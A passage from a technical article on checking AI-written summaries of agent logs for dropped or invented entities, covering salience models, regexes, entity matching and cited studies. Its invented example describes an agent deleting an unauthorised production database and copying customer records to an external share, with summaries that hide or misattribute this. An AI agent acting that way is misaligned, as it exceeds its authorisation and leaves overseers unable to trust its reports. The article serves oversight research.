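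An organisation can instead set a policy listing the details a summary must include for each type of action. For a deletion, these might be the target, who asked for it and what they asked for. For a transfer, they might be the amount and the recipient. This suits agents well because they act by calling tools, and the log often records each call's file, recipient or amount separately. Authorised targets are harder to extract because users state them in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of standing instructions. This list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions inserted for the test, while the summaries captured 1% to 12%.

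Fixed fields cover only the harms their designers thought of. Anthropic's reviewers would have missed the attempts to buy explosive precursors if their system had flagged only the uses on its list. The fields must also require specific values, since Nagarajan and colleagues' ledgers with seven fixed sections kept fewer identifiers than ordinary prose did.

The most literal way to apply the test is to simulate the decision. According to Lin and colleagues, an earlier system, MED-OMIT, lists the facts in a medical conversation, finds those missing from the note, and weights each by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. For a log, an AI monitor could judge the facts repeatedly, with a different entity removed each time. That takes at least one run per entity, and more if the monitor's verdict varies between runs. The method also fails when two facts each justify the same verdict, as the deletion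 and the copying do in the invented log. And if the monitor doesn't identify orders-prod-2 as a production system, removing the name won't change the verdict.

The remaining option is to learn from summaries that people wrote in the past, which is how OmitEHR works.

### How OmitEHR finds omissions

OmitEHR checks AI-written accounts of a patient's hospital stay, a standard part of the discharge summary. It estimates which sentences in the patient's notes belong in the account, then checks whether the account covers them.

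Lin and colleagues, who work at Stanford, collected 5,000 past admissions with summaries that clinicians had written before language models came into wide use, and trained the salience model on 3,500 of them. GPT-5-mini compared each of 2.9 million sentences from the notes with the clinician's summary. It labelled a sentence 2 if the summary stated the same fact, and 1 if the sentence supported something in the summary but added a value, time or method that the summary left out. All other sentences got a 0. The salience of a sentence s in a record S is then

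salience(s) = P(label of s > 0, given S),

the probability that a clinician's summary would reflect it at least indirectly. The model estimates this from the wording of the sentence, the sentences around it, and features such as its position and section heading. On 750 admissions kept out of training, it reached an AUROC of 0.828. GPT-5-mini reached 0.806 when asked to judge importance directly, and a simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.767.

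To check a new summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the record and keeps the 100 most salient, without duplicates. A language model labels each of these 0, 1 or 2 for how well the AI-written summary covers it. The candidate omissions are

top 100 by salience ∩ {s : coverage(s) = 0}.

On the 25 summaries used for the clinicians' review, a quarter of the top 100 sentences had a coverage of 0. Checking a summary took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same models score every sentence for importance cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much. That cost also grows with the length of the record, while OmitEHR sends at most 100 sentences to the language model. Labelling all 5,000 past admissions added a one-time cost of $678.

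For each of the 25 summaries, two board-certified clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and the ten highest-ranked from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini scored every sentence. They didn't know which method had produced each candidate. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's candidates per summary as clinically meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 of the other pipeline's. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 of OmitEHR's and 0.7 of the other pipeline's. When they rejected one of OmitEHR's candidates, it was usually because they thought it unimportant, so judging importance was harder for OmitEHR than checking coverage.

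The review measured how many flags were right, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. OmitEHR probably missed many, because an average admission had about 220 salient sentences by GPT-5-mini's labels, and most of these could not fit into the top 100. The salience model's lead is also uncertain, because its ranking was not significantly different from GPT-5-mini's on 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled.

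For an overseer, the coverage labels are a more serious problem. A sentence labelled 1 counts as covered even though it contains a value the summary lacks. Because Summary A says "deleted two databases", the log line about orders-prod-2 would probably be labelled 1, and OmitEHR would not flag the missing name. It would be more likely to flag the copied records, which Summary A doesn't mention at all. A version for logs would have to check each required entity separately.

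### Whether oversight has similar training data

An oversight version would need thousands of logs, each paired with a report by someone who had read it. Incident reports and reviewers' case notes are the obvious candidates, but people write them mainly after something has looked wrong. A model trained on them would learn what mattered in incidents that someone noticed, but little about incidents that look routine.

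The source of OmitEHR's training data is also hard to reproduce for agent logs. Clinicians wrote hospital summaries for decades before models could do it. There are no decades of human-written summaries for agent logs, because the agents are language models and models soon began summarising their logs too. A checker trained on those summaries would learn to repeat their omissions.

An organisation could instead identify important log entries by recording which ones its reviewers open before they decide. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work that similarly treated the notes a clinician opened before writing as the relevant ones. But if the reviewers start from a summary, as Anthropic's do, they will mostly open the entries it mentions. Important lines are also much rarer in long agent logs, which may contain only one, than in the hospital records, where about 36% of sentences were salient.

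Fixed fields are the most practical starting point for agent logs. A rubric can cover what the fields miss, and simulated decisions can test whether the list is complete.

### The required list for the example log

Applied to the invented log, the decision test gives seven required entities.

| Required entity | Role in the log | What the overseer needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| M. Osei | Asked for two deletions; listed as approver | Asking what they really approved |
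| orders-test-1 | Authorised and deleted | Comparing the request with the result |
| orders-test-2 | Authorised, not found | Seeing that the agent chose a substitute |
| orders-prod-2 | Deleted without authorisation | Recognising the violation and restoring the data |
| 4,180 | Number of customer records copied | Judging how serious the leak is |
| ext-share-09 | Destination of the records | Closing the share and finding out who had access |
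| INC-5521 | Ticket that names M. Osei as approver | Checking the claimed approval |

The entry with the weakest case for being on the list is orders-test-1, since M. Osei had asked for it to be deleted. It stays because the overseer needs the complete request to see which deletion falls outside it. The agent's name, deploy-7, is not on the list because the overseer already knows whose log it is. It would be required if several agents shared the log.

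Summary A contains only one of the seven entities, M. Osei. Summary B contains all seven, but the accusation in it is against the wrong party, so the list has to record each entity's role as well as its name.

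## Extracting and matching entities by rule

Every rule-based cross-check follows the same algorithm:

1. Extract the entities from the source and from the summary.
2. Normalise them, so that trivial differences such as capital letters disappear.
3. Match the entities in one text against those in the other.
4. Report the ones that have no match.

The model may have invented an entity in the summary that has no match in the source, and may have dropped a required entity in the source that has no match in the summary. Programs already make similar checks on other kinds of document. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) describes one that compares the identifiers cited in the body of a technical standard with its reference list, and reports any that appear in only one of the two. Another, which audits the AI-written gene descriptions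 in *Affinage* (2026), found 66 (0.34%) that cited a paper outside the set the model had to work from.

### Structured log fields

Entities are easier to extract from a log than from prose because software writes much of the log in labelled fields. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, lists fields for an agent's identifier, the conversation, each tool's name, and each call's arguments and result. A program can extract "orders-prod-2" from the arguments of a deletion without having to work out whether it is a name. If a transfer tool has an argument called "recipient", that label also gives the entity's role.

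The fields may be incomplete. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording message text optional and allows software to shorten or filter it. Without the messages, authorised targets that a summary names correctly would look invented. Some arguments are also free text. A command-line agent puts a whole command into one argument, and the program still has to find the file names in it.

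Many older systems log only lines of text. A cross-check needs the parts of those lines that vary, such as user names, IP addresses and numbers. According to *DeepParse* (2026), the standard tools for such logs group similar messages well but often fail to pick out these parts.

Structured log fields help more with finding dropped entities than invented ones. To look for dropped entities, the program can take each required value from the log and search the summary for it. An invented entity has no field in the log, so the program has to recognise it in the summary's prose.

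### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `INC-[0-9]{4}` matches "INC-" followed by four digits, so it finds INC-5521 in the invented log and INC-5512 in Summary A. The pattern `[a-z]+-[a-z]+-[0-9]+` matches all three database names and ext-share-09 but not deploy-7, which has only one hyphen.

Patterns work best for strict formats. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) uses them for IP addresses, file hashes, email addresses, timestamps and CVE identifiers, the standard numbers for known software flaws. The usual measure of an extractor is F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a system for finding personal data, the rules scored 1.00 on email addresses and 0.955 on bank cards, but only 0.604 on phone numbers, probably because people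 write phone numbers in many ways.

Patterns miss few identifiers even in prose, but they also match many other strings. Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Reliable Indicators*, tested a rule-based tool on ten cyberattack reports containing 517 indicators of compromise, which are addresses, file hashes and similar values that point to an attack. The tool missed nine, mostly because a line break had split the value, or because it got the type wrong or matched only part of the string. It also reported 126 false positives. Of these, 52 were harmless addresses such as github.com, which wouldn't affect a cross-check that only tests whether a value is in both texts. Others were misreadings, such as treating "do.zip" as a web address. Partial matches are more dangerous, because a pattern that stops after one digit would treat orders-prod-2 and orders-prod-21 as the same database.

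A rule can extract every entity in a log, but it doesn't separate the important ones from the rest. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) used 45 logs of malware running on isolated test machines. All 1,472 labelled indicators were in the logs, so a rule that took every recorded file, registry key and network address captured them all, along with 15,019 other values. Three language models from 2026, told to pick out the malicious values, found only 25% to 31% of the indicators, although 51% to 78% of what they reported was right. They tended to choose values that looked malicious and to overlook ordinary-looking file paths that the malware had changed. Because the models had to select values as well as extract them, the test doesn't show that they are bad at copying out every value. The results suggest using a rule for extraction and a list of required entities, drawn up in advance, for selection.

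A pattern cannot find a value that the text never spells out. On the malicious scripts in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), regular expressions matched some language models on recall, but other models recovered values that the scripts did not spell out, for example where a script worked through a series of web domains. Similarly, when an agent deletes files with a loop, its log does not spell out every file name. A summary that correctly names one of the missing files would contain an entity the program cannot find in the source.

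### Lists of known names

A name such as "M. Osei" has no distinctive format, but it is probably in the staff directory. An organisation can give the program lists of its staff, machines, databases and accounts, and the program searches the source and the summary for every name on them. A list can also include facts that can't be determined from the name alone, such as which databases are in production.

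Matching against a list finds only the names on it. The company's inventory may not include an external share like ext-share-09 or a machine that the agent created five minutes earlier. The program can fill this gap by adding every value from the log's fields to the list. It will still miss people and machines that the summariser invented, unless an invented name happens to exist elsewhere in the company. Short or common names cause false matches, so a server called "main" would seem to appear in many summaries.

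### Named-entity recognition

A named-entity recogniser is a trained model that marks names in a text and labels each as a person, organisation, date and so on. It uses the surrounding words, so it can find M. Osei without a directory, but it can also mistake other text for a person's name.

A recogniser normally gives the same output for the same text, so a cross-check that uses one is still repeatable. But it is trained on examples and makes mistakes, which it also repeats. The English model en_core_web_trf, from the software library spaCy, has a reported precision of 0.901 and recall of 0.903, so it misses about one entity in ten. Its 18 labels include people, organisations, dates and money, but none is for accounts, files, hosts or ticket numbers.

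Recognisers do worse on unfamiliar names. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) tested several that run on an ordinary computer. spaCy's small model had an F1 of 0.595 on news but 0.261 on informal online text, where 98% of the names were absent from the standard training data. GLiNER-large, which lets users specify their own labels, scored 0.739 on the news and 0.599 on the informal text. Most machine and file names in an agent's log would also be new to a recogniser.

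*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) reports much lower scores on a mixture of ten datasets, with none of eight systems above 0.14. These scores probably reflect mismatched labels and boundaries as much as missed entities. For example, Microsoft's Presidio scored only 0.13 on email addresses, even though it has a pattern for them. But spaCy scored zero on email addresses simply because it has no label for them.

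If the recogniser misses an invented name in the summary, the program never checks it and the error goes unreported. If it misses a real name in the source, the correct name in the summary looks invented. The program can prevent most of these false alarms by searching the raw source for the name before reporting it.

### Matching from strict to loose

Once the program has both lists, it needs a rule for when two entries count as the same. The table lists the rules from strictest to loosest.

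| Rule | Example of a match | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | INC-5521 and INC-5521 | Identifiers, file paths |
| Normalised | orders-prod-2 and "Orders Prod 2" | Names with one standard spelling |
| Alias table | M. Osei and the account name "mosei" | People, organisations, renamed machines |
| Rounding tolerance | 4,180 and "about 4,200" | Amounts |
| Derived value | Two deletion entries and "two databases" | Counts and totals |
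| Calendar-aware date | 5 March 2026 and "last Thursday" | Dates and times |

Requiring an exact match for identifiers is reasonable because today's models can copy them. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that frontier models that accurately copied random strings failed on long runs of a single character. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes returned too many, too few or none. Few identifiers contain such runs, so it is better to treat a wrong digit in a ticket number as an error than as a variation in style.

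Measures of overall similarity hide small errors in identifiers. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents, that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless but scores nearly perfectly on word error rate, a standard measure of transcription. Character similarity has the same problem. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses it to check that passages quoted by a model come from a document, and accepts those that score above 0.85. That threshold suits a long quotation with a stray comma, but it would also match INC-5512 with INC-5521, which score 0.875, and orders-test-1 with orders-test-2, which score 0.923.

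Normalising can make different identifiers match. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines AI test results from sources that spell the same names differently. Its program puts names in lower case and replaces each run of punctuation or spaces with one separator, so "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" all become the same key. But lower-casing would also merge Report.txt and report.txt, which are different files on most Linux systems. Removing hyphens altogether would turn both web-1-12 and web-11-2 into web112.

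Reuel and colleagues limit this risk by trying the strict rules first. Their matcher looks for the exact string in an alias table, then for a normalised version, and then removes a few known suffixes. Anything still unmatched keeps its original spelling and goes to a person for review. On random samples of 200 names of each kind, the matcher was right for 98.3% of AI models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. It would probably do worse on new data, since the team had refined its rules on the collection the samples came from. They kept the list of suffixes short to avoid merging different models. For machine names, the list should be empty, because the number at the end is often the only difference between two machines.

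Alias tables supply background knowledge that a simple rule lacks. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) compared rules with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A word-overlap rule did as well as the model at deciding whether two shop listings described the same product (F1 of 0.950 against 0.948). The rule did better mainly where the listings shared an exact product code but had different descriptions. The model was better at spotting wrong manufacturers, scoring 0.833 against 0.721. The rule for that task flagged every product whose title lacked the manufacturer's name, including "SYMC Backup Exec", which Symantec did make. An alias linking SYMC to Symantec would have prevented that false alarm. The product-matching test was fairly easy because Shrestha paired non-matching listings at random, which would rarely produce a near miss like INC-5512.

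### Why tolerance suits amounts and not identifiers

Summaries often change numbers legitimately. *EpiNarrate* (2026), a system that summarises epidemic projections, allows "5%" for 4.8% and "16.6% reduction" for −16.6%. It also allows 78,487 when the source gives only 208,683 and 130,196, because 78,487 is the difference between them. EpiNarrate uses a language model to make these allowances, but a program can make similar ones by fixed rules.

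The rule for rounding accepts a value v in the summary for a value s in the source if

|v − s| / |s| ≤ t,

where t is the tolerance. At 5%, a source value of 4,180 accepts anything from 3,971 to 4,389, including the natural rounding to 4,200. If the program treats the number in INC-5521 in the same way, it accepts every whole number from 5,245 to 5,797. That range contains 552 wrong ticket numbers, and 5512 is one of them.

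A smaller tolerance doesn't help. Rounding 4,180 to 4,200 changes it by 0.48%, while ticket numbers 5512 and 5521 differ by only 0.16%, so any tolerance loose enough to accept the rounding also accepts the wrong ticket. Numerical closeness is meaningless for identifiers, since tickets with similar numbers may be unrelated.

The program therefore has to determine each entity's type before choosing a matching rule. One way to do this is to extract the identifiers and remove them from the text before looking for amounts. Otherwise, a pattern for numbers will match the 5521 in INC-5521 and the 7 in deploy-7.

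When an amount is near a limit, the program should also check that the values in the summary and the source are on the same side of that limit. If agents may spend up to $10,000, a 5% tolerance alone would accept "$9,900" for a purchase of $10,200 and hide the breach.

Derived values are even riskier, because a program that tries enough calculations will find one that fits. A log with 100 different numbers has 4,950 pairs, each with a sum and a difference, so an invented total could easily match one of these results by accident. It is safer to allow only specific calculations, such as counting the deletions or adding up the payments to one recipient. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) applies this approach to clinical trial reports, with separate programs that recompute counts, percentages, denominators and totals.

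To match dates, the program has to know when the summariser wrote the summary and in which time zone. An action logged at 02:14 UTC on 5 March happened on the evening of 4 March in New York, so a summary could correctly give either date.

### The Composite Hallucination Index

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, combine most of these methods into a single score for a summary, the Composite Hallucination Index. The index has three parts, for entities, relations and quantities, and takes about four seconds per document to run on an ordinary processor.

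The entity part uses spaCy's en_core_web_trf to extract three sets of entities: S from the source, R from a human-written reference summary, and G from the summary under test. It calculates five terms, where n(X) is the number of entities in set X.

| Term | Formula | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| a, in all three texts | 3n(S∩R∩G) / (n(S) + n(R) + n(G)) | Raises it |
| b, shared with the reference | 2n(R∩G) / (n(R) + n(G)) | Raises it |
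| c, shared with the source | 2n(S∩G) / (n(S) + n(G)) | Lowers it |
| d, in neither source nor reference | n(G − (S∪R)) / n(G) | Lowers it |
| m, missing from the summary | (n(R) − n(S∩R) + n(S∩R∩G)) / (n(R) + n(G)) | Lowers it |

The entity score is then

(eᵃ + eᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ + eᵐ),

and a higher score means a more faithful summary. Katwe and colleagues intended c to penalise details that the human writer chose to leave out, although the formula also counts those the writer kept.

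The term m is meant to penalize omissions, but its formula can lower the penalty when a summary omits more. Suppose the source has three entities and the reference keeps two of them. A summary with both gets an m of 0.50, and a summary with only one gets 0.33. The overall entity score still falls, from 0.51 to 0.47, but only because a and b fall.

The relation part works similarly on triples of subject, verb and object, such as "deploy-7, deletes, orders-prod-2". It adds a sixth term for triples that are only partly right, and it treats two triples as the same if a language model's numerical representations of them are at least 0.85 similar. This part could catch Summary B, which has the right names in the wrong roles. However, two triples that differ only in their subject might still pass as the same. The quantity part accepts exact matches, values within 5%, derived values and calendar-aware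 date matches.

The index is the harmonic mean of the three scores,

3 / (1/entity + 1/relation + 1/quantity),

which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. In one of the paper's examples, a summary gives a company's growth as 18% when the source has 12%. The parts score 0.92, 0.89 and 0.36, and the index is 0.61, compared with an ordinary average of 0.72. But the published formulas cannot produce these scores. Since a and b are at most 1 and the other terms at least 0, the entity score can never exceed 2e / (2e + 3), or about 0.64.

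### How well the index agrees with people

Katwe and colleagues tested the index on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Experts rated the summaries for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance, but only consistency is about faithfulness. The table gives rank correlations with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. MiniCheck is a trained model that judges whether the source supports each sentence of a summary.

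| Compared with | Full index | Relation part alone | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 systems, average of all four ratings | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 16 systems, relevance | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 16 systems, coherence | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 16 systems, consistency | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1,600 single summaries, consistency | 0.084 | Not reported | 0.380 |

The index's headline figure of 0.66 was the highest of any measure compared, but it comes largely from relevance and coherence. On consistency the index reached only 0.25, which is not statistically significant with 16 systems. On that dimension, the relation part alone did twice as well as all three parts combined.

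The index is almost useless to an overseer deciding whether to trust a particular summary. Its correlation is 0.084, lower than the 0.139 of ROUGE-L, an old measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Katwe and colleagues point out that 81.6% of the summaries had the top rating for consistency, which leaves little variation to predict. But MiniCheck reached 0.380 on the same summaries. The researchers recommend MiniCheck for flagging individual summaries and their own index for comparing systems.

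The separate parts may be more useful to an overseer than the combined score. They are almost uncorrelated, so each seems to pick up different errors. Katwe and colleagues found that wrong relations were the most common kind of error in news, medical and legal text, at 43% to 52%, and wrong quantities in financial text, at 39%. A program that only matched names would miss most of these relation and quantity errors.

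Synonyms can reverse the index's ranking. In a medical example, a good summary used "heart attack" where the source had "myocardial infarction", and a bad summary made up conditions. The good summary scored 0.299 and the bad one 0.339, because the program counted the synonyms as inventions. Katwe and colleagues mapped both texts to a medical dictionary that gives all the names for a condition the same code. The good summary then had the higher entity score (0.470 against 0.345), but the index as a whole still put the bad summary slightly ahead, at 0.357 against 0.353. Across 50 medical articles, the mapping raised the average entity score by only 0.007. Agent logs have fewer such synonyms, but a machine with both a name and an IP address would cause the same problem.

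The greatest obstacle to using the index for oversight is that it needs a reference summary. It measures omissions against what a person chose to include, and an overseer who had a reliable human summary of the log would not need the AI's. The overseer cannot leave the reference out either, because when R is empty, a and b are always zero, and a summary that kept every entity in the source would get the same entity score, 0.298, as one that invented all of its entities.

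## Checking that everything named in the summary is in the source

The simplest use of extraction and matching is to look for invented entities by searching the source for every entity named in the summary. This check does not require a list of required entities or a human-written summary for comparison, so an organisation can run it on any summary whose source it has kept.

### Source precision

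Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned this check into a score:

source precision = (summary entities found in the source) / (all summary entities).

Summary A names deploy-7, M. Osei and INC-5512. The log contains the first two but not the ticket number, so the source precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The "two" in "two databases" is a count, which the program checks separately against the number of deletions.

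An overseer needs the list of unmatched entities more than the score. If Summary A had named 20 entities and only the ticket number were wrong, it would score 0.95 and still send the overseer to the wrong record. But a program that flags every summary with an unmatched entity will raise many false alarms on long summaries. If each entity that is in the source had a 1% chance of going unmatched, independently of the others, the program would flag 18% of the summaries that name 20 entities, all of them in the source.

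A wrong value can also match something in the source by accident. There are 10,000 possible four-digit ticket numbers, so if a log lists 500 tickets, a random wrong number has a 5% chance of being among them. The risk is probably higher in practice, because a summariser is more likely to confuse two tickets from the same log than to pick a number at random.

Nan and colleagues measured source precision on news summaries by BART, a language model from 2019. One of their datasets, XSUM, uses the first sentence of each article as its summary and the rest as the source. The source often doesn't repeat the names in the first sentence, so only 79% of the names in these human-written summaries were in the source. A model trained on them learned to add names too. In one case it compared coffee drinking in Italy and the Netherlands with the UK, which the source didn't mention.

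The researchers then removed training sentences that contained unmatched names, which eliminated about a third of the XSUM examples. BART's source precision on XSUM rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, and to 99.0% when they also trained the model to list the important names before writing the summary. On CNN/Daily Mail, another news dataset, where the human-written summaries add far fewer names, BART's source precision was 99.4% even without the filtering.

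The original measure is too loose for agent logs. It accepts a multi-word name if any word in it, other than words like "the", is in the source. That lets "Barack Obama" match an article that says only "Obama", but it would also let "K. Osei" match "M. Osei". Nan and colleagues left out dates, times and numbers because their formats vary, and they used spaCy, which has no label for databases or tickets. On Summary A, their program would probably count only M. Osei and give a perfect score.

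### Invented entities in current models

Current models seem to invent few identifiers when they can copy them from text they are given. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 logs from a simulated banking agent and asked which earlier records contained a certain value, such as an account number, and which of those the agent had cited. Even with all the evidence they needed, the models got the question about citations wrong in 58 of 256 answers. None of the 58 wrong answers named a record that didn't exist. The more common errors were adding a real record that didn't belong and saying they couldn't tell.

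Recalling an identifier is harder than copying it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested frontier models on matching phrases from clinical notes to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The models sometimes gave codes that do not exist. At least half of the phrases that most often led to invented codes did have a real code in the answer key. A log summariser would face a similar task if it tried to supply the name of a server that a user had called "the usual backup server".

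Models also misquote logs. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three models examined records of coding agents and quoted passages as evidence for their conclusions. A program searched the records for every quotation and could not find 4% of those from Claude Sonnet 5, 7% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some may be small misquotations rather than inventions, but an overseer who searched the log for the quoted words would find nothing either way.

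Broader counts of hallucination are higher. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found at least one hallucination in 12 of 40 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM gave about a fixed set of documents. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM and 40% for each of the others. These figures include every kind of unsupported claim, so they are weak evidence about names in particular.

### Names that are true but not in the source

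A name that is missing from the source may still be correct. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) describe a summary that mentions "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" when the article says only "Mr Juncker". They labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries that BART generated from XSUM articles.

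| Status of the entity | Share |
|---|---|
| The article supports it | 67.7% |
| Not supported, but true | 15.5% |
| Not supported, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| From the article, but misused | 1.9% |

A program that only checked whether an entity appeared in the article was 92.9% accurate at predicting whether the article supported it, and 81.3% accurate at predicting whether it was true. Cao and colleagues' own classifier compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the entity with and without the article. It was no better than the simple program at predicting whether the article supported the entity, but was 91.0% accurate at predicting whether the entity was true. Neither test included the misused entities.

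Many of the true details that summaries add are closely related to something in the source. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, found that 59.9% of the places named in XSUM's human-written summaries were missing from the articles. Of these, 31.6% were directly linked to an entity in the article in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, Wikidata links the village of Wimblington to Cambridgeshire.

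An overseer could benefit from similar additions. For example, knowing that ext-share-09 belongs to a contractor would help the overseer decide whom to call, but the log may not include that fact. But an overseer reads the summary to learn what the log shows, and a correct name can be part of a false claim. If a summary said that "J. Lindqvist, head of data," approved the deletion, the name and title might be right even though Lindqvist approved nothing. Background facts also change. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata gives the current US president, who may not have been in office when the article appeared. A company's inventory may likewise give a server's current owner rather than last month's.

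Correct guesses are a problem too. The banking agents that Yun and colleagues studied cited their inputs with labels such as "in-3". In 28 of the 64 cases, a reader needed a table showing which record each label meant. In one condition the researchers withheld the table, so the reader should have answered that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet instead named specific records in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those answers were correct. An overseer would have had no way to tell the four wrong answers from the others.

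An overseer should not assume an entity appears in the log just because it is correct. It is better to make the staff directory or inventory a second source. The summariser can then add background from that source if it labels the addition and the program checks the addition against the version in force at the time. The program should flag anything found in neither source, even if it later turns out to be correct.

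### Checking quotations and line references

A stricter check requires the summariser to back each claim with a quotation or a line reference, which a program then looks up. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that enforces this in code, so no model can override it. A quotation must appear in the cited passage as one continuous stretch of at least two words and eight characters. The program ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks. It drops any quotation that fails, along with any assertion that has no valid quotation left. The minimum length stops a model from quoting a single common word, but it would also reject INC-5521 because it is only one word, so a version for logs would need an exception for identifiers.

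Writers often make legitimate changes to quotations. Lawyers, for instance, write "[W]here" when they capitalise a word from the middle of a sentence. The instructions in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) handle this by leaving the altered word out of the search. Other checks allow an ellipsis, which is risky with logs. The quotation "M. Osei asks agent deploy-7 to delete … orders-prod-2" uses only words from the example log, in their original order, but it joins the start of the 02:14 entry to the end of the 02:16 entry and so describes a request that nobody made. The program can prevent this by requiring each quotation to come from a single entry.

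References need checking as well. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that a model cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. A program can check that the cited line exists and contains every entity in the sentence that cites it. If the line doesn't exist, the program should report this instead of looking for a similar one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system for legal rules that looks for similar text when a citation fails, and says the system may occasionally attach a rule to a related but incorrect clause.

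Several tools for auditing AI transcripts already do part of this work:

- Inspect Scout, which NIST, the US standards agency, says the UK AI Security Institute built with the company Meridian Labs, numbers the messages in a transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, it then turns references such as "M1" in a model's explanation into links to the original messages.
- Petri, a tool for testing models' behaviour, has a judge model that cites specific messages to justify its scores. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.
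- Docent, a transcript viewer, gives every message an address, such as T0B3 for a block in the first transcript, as Transluce's *Transcript* documents.

These links make the evidence much quicker to find, but a link to a real message doesn't prove that the message supports the claim. BioCypher's *Deep Judgment for Templates* documents a tool that also compares the words of a quotation with the source. Its score is the length of the longest matching stretch divided by the length of the quotation. The quotation "deploy-7 opens ticket INC-5512" would score 0.93 against the log even though the ticket number is wrong.

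Requiring quotations can expose errors even in careful human writing. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had to include a quotation supporting every quantitative claim about outside sources before it was published. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. One contradicted its source and the other four were too broad, although the author had read the papers and was under no deadline.

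A quotation can also be genuine but leave much of the claim unsupported. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines, with a quotation for each claim. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but a model-based judge found that they fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. The usual problem was incomplete quotations. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus's claims with full support rose to 85.1%.

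### Why Summary B passes

Summary B names M. Osei, deploy-7, the three databases, 4,180, ext-share-09 and INC-5521. All eight are in the log, so its source precision is 1, compared with 0.67 for Summary A. Summary B gets the higher score even though it wrongly attributes the agent's actions to M. Osei.

The check fails because it reduces each text to a set of names, which doesn't record who did what. Any sentence built from the same names gets the same score, including these false ones:

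| What is wrong | False sentence | Entities found |
|---|---|---|
| Role | M. Osei deleted orders-prod-2. | 2 of 2 |
| Negation | deploy-7 did not delete orders-prod-2. | 2 of 2 |
| Order | deploy-7 opened INC-5521 before it deleted orders-prod-2. | 3 of 3 |

Better extraction would not help, since each entity is correct on its own. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports the same difficulty with an automated system that marked false entities in model-written text. When the error was in the relation between entities, the system often marked a longer phrase because it could not attribute the error to one name.

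In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge 290 named entities from 50 BART summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. Of the entities missing from the article, 71% were hallucinations. Of those in the article, the summaries used 10% wrongly, and this rate was the same whether or not the entity matched the article's wording exactly. Since 63% of the entities in the article matched exactly, a check for exact matches would have passed roughly 63% of the misused ones.

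The researchers had deliberately included many unmatched entities in their sample. In the summaries they sampled from, only 4.6% of entities were unmatched on average. If the same error rates held there, misused entities would outnumber hallucinated ones by about three to one. Cao and colleagues found the opposite on XSUM, where only 1.9% of entities were misused, but models trained on XSUM learn to add names. A log summariser mostly copies names, so its errors may look more like those in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

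Choosing summaries by source precision reduces invented names but leaves many other errors. Akani and colleagues generated many summaries of each article and kept those with the fewest entities that had no match in the article. On XSUM, 21% of the chosen summaries had an unmatched entity, compared with 52% of standard summaries. Annotators checked ten examples by hand and found that the share of entities used correctly rose from 49% to 62%.

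### Checking who did what

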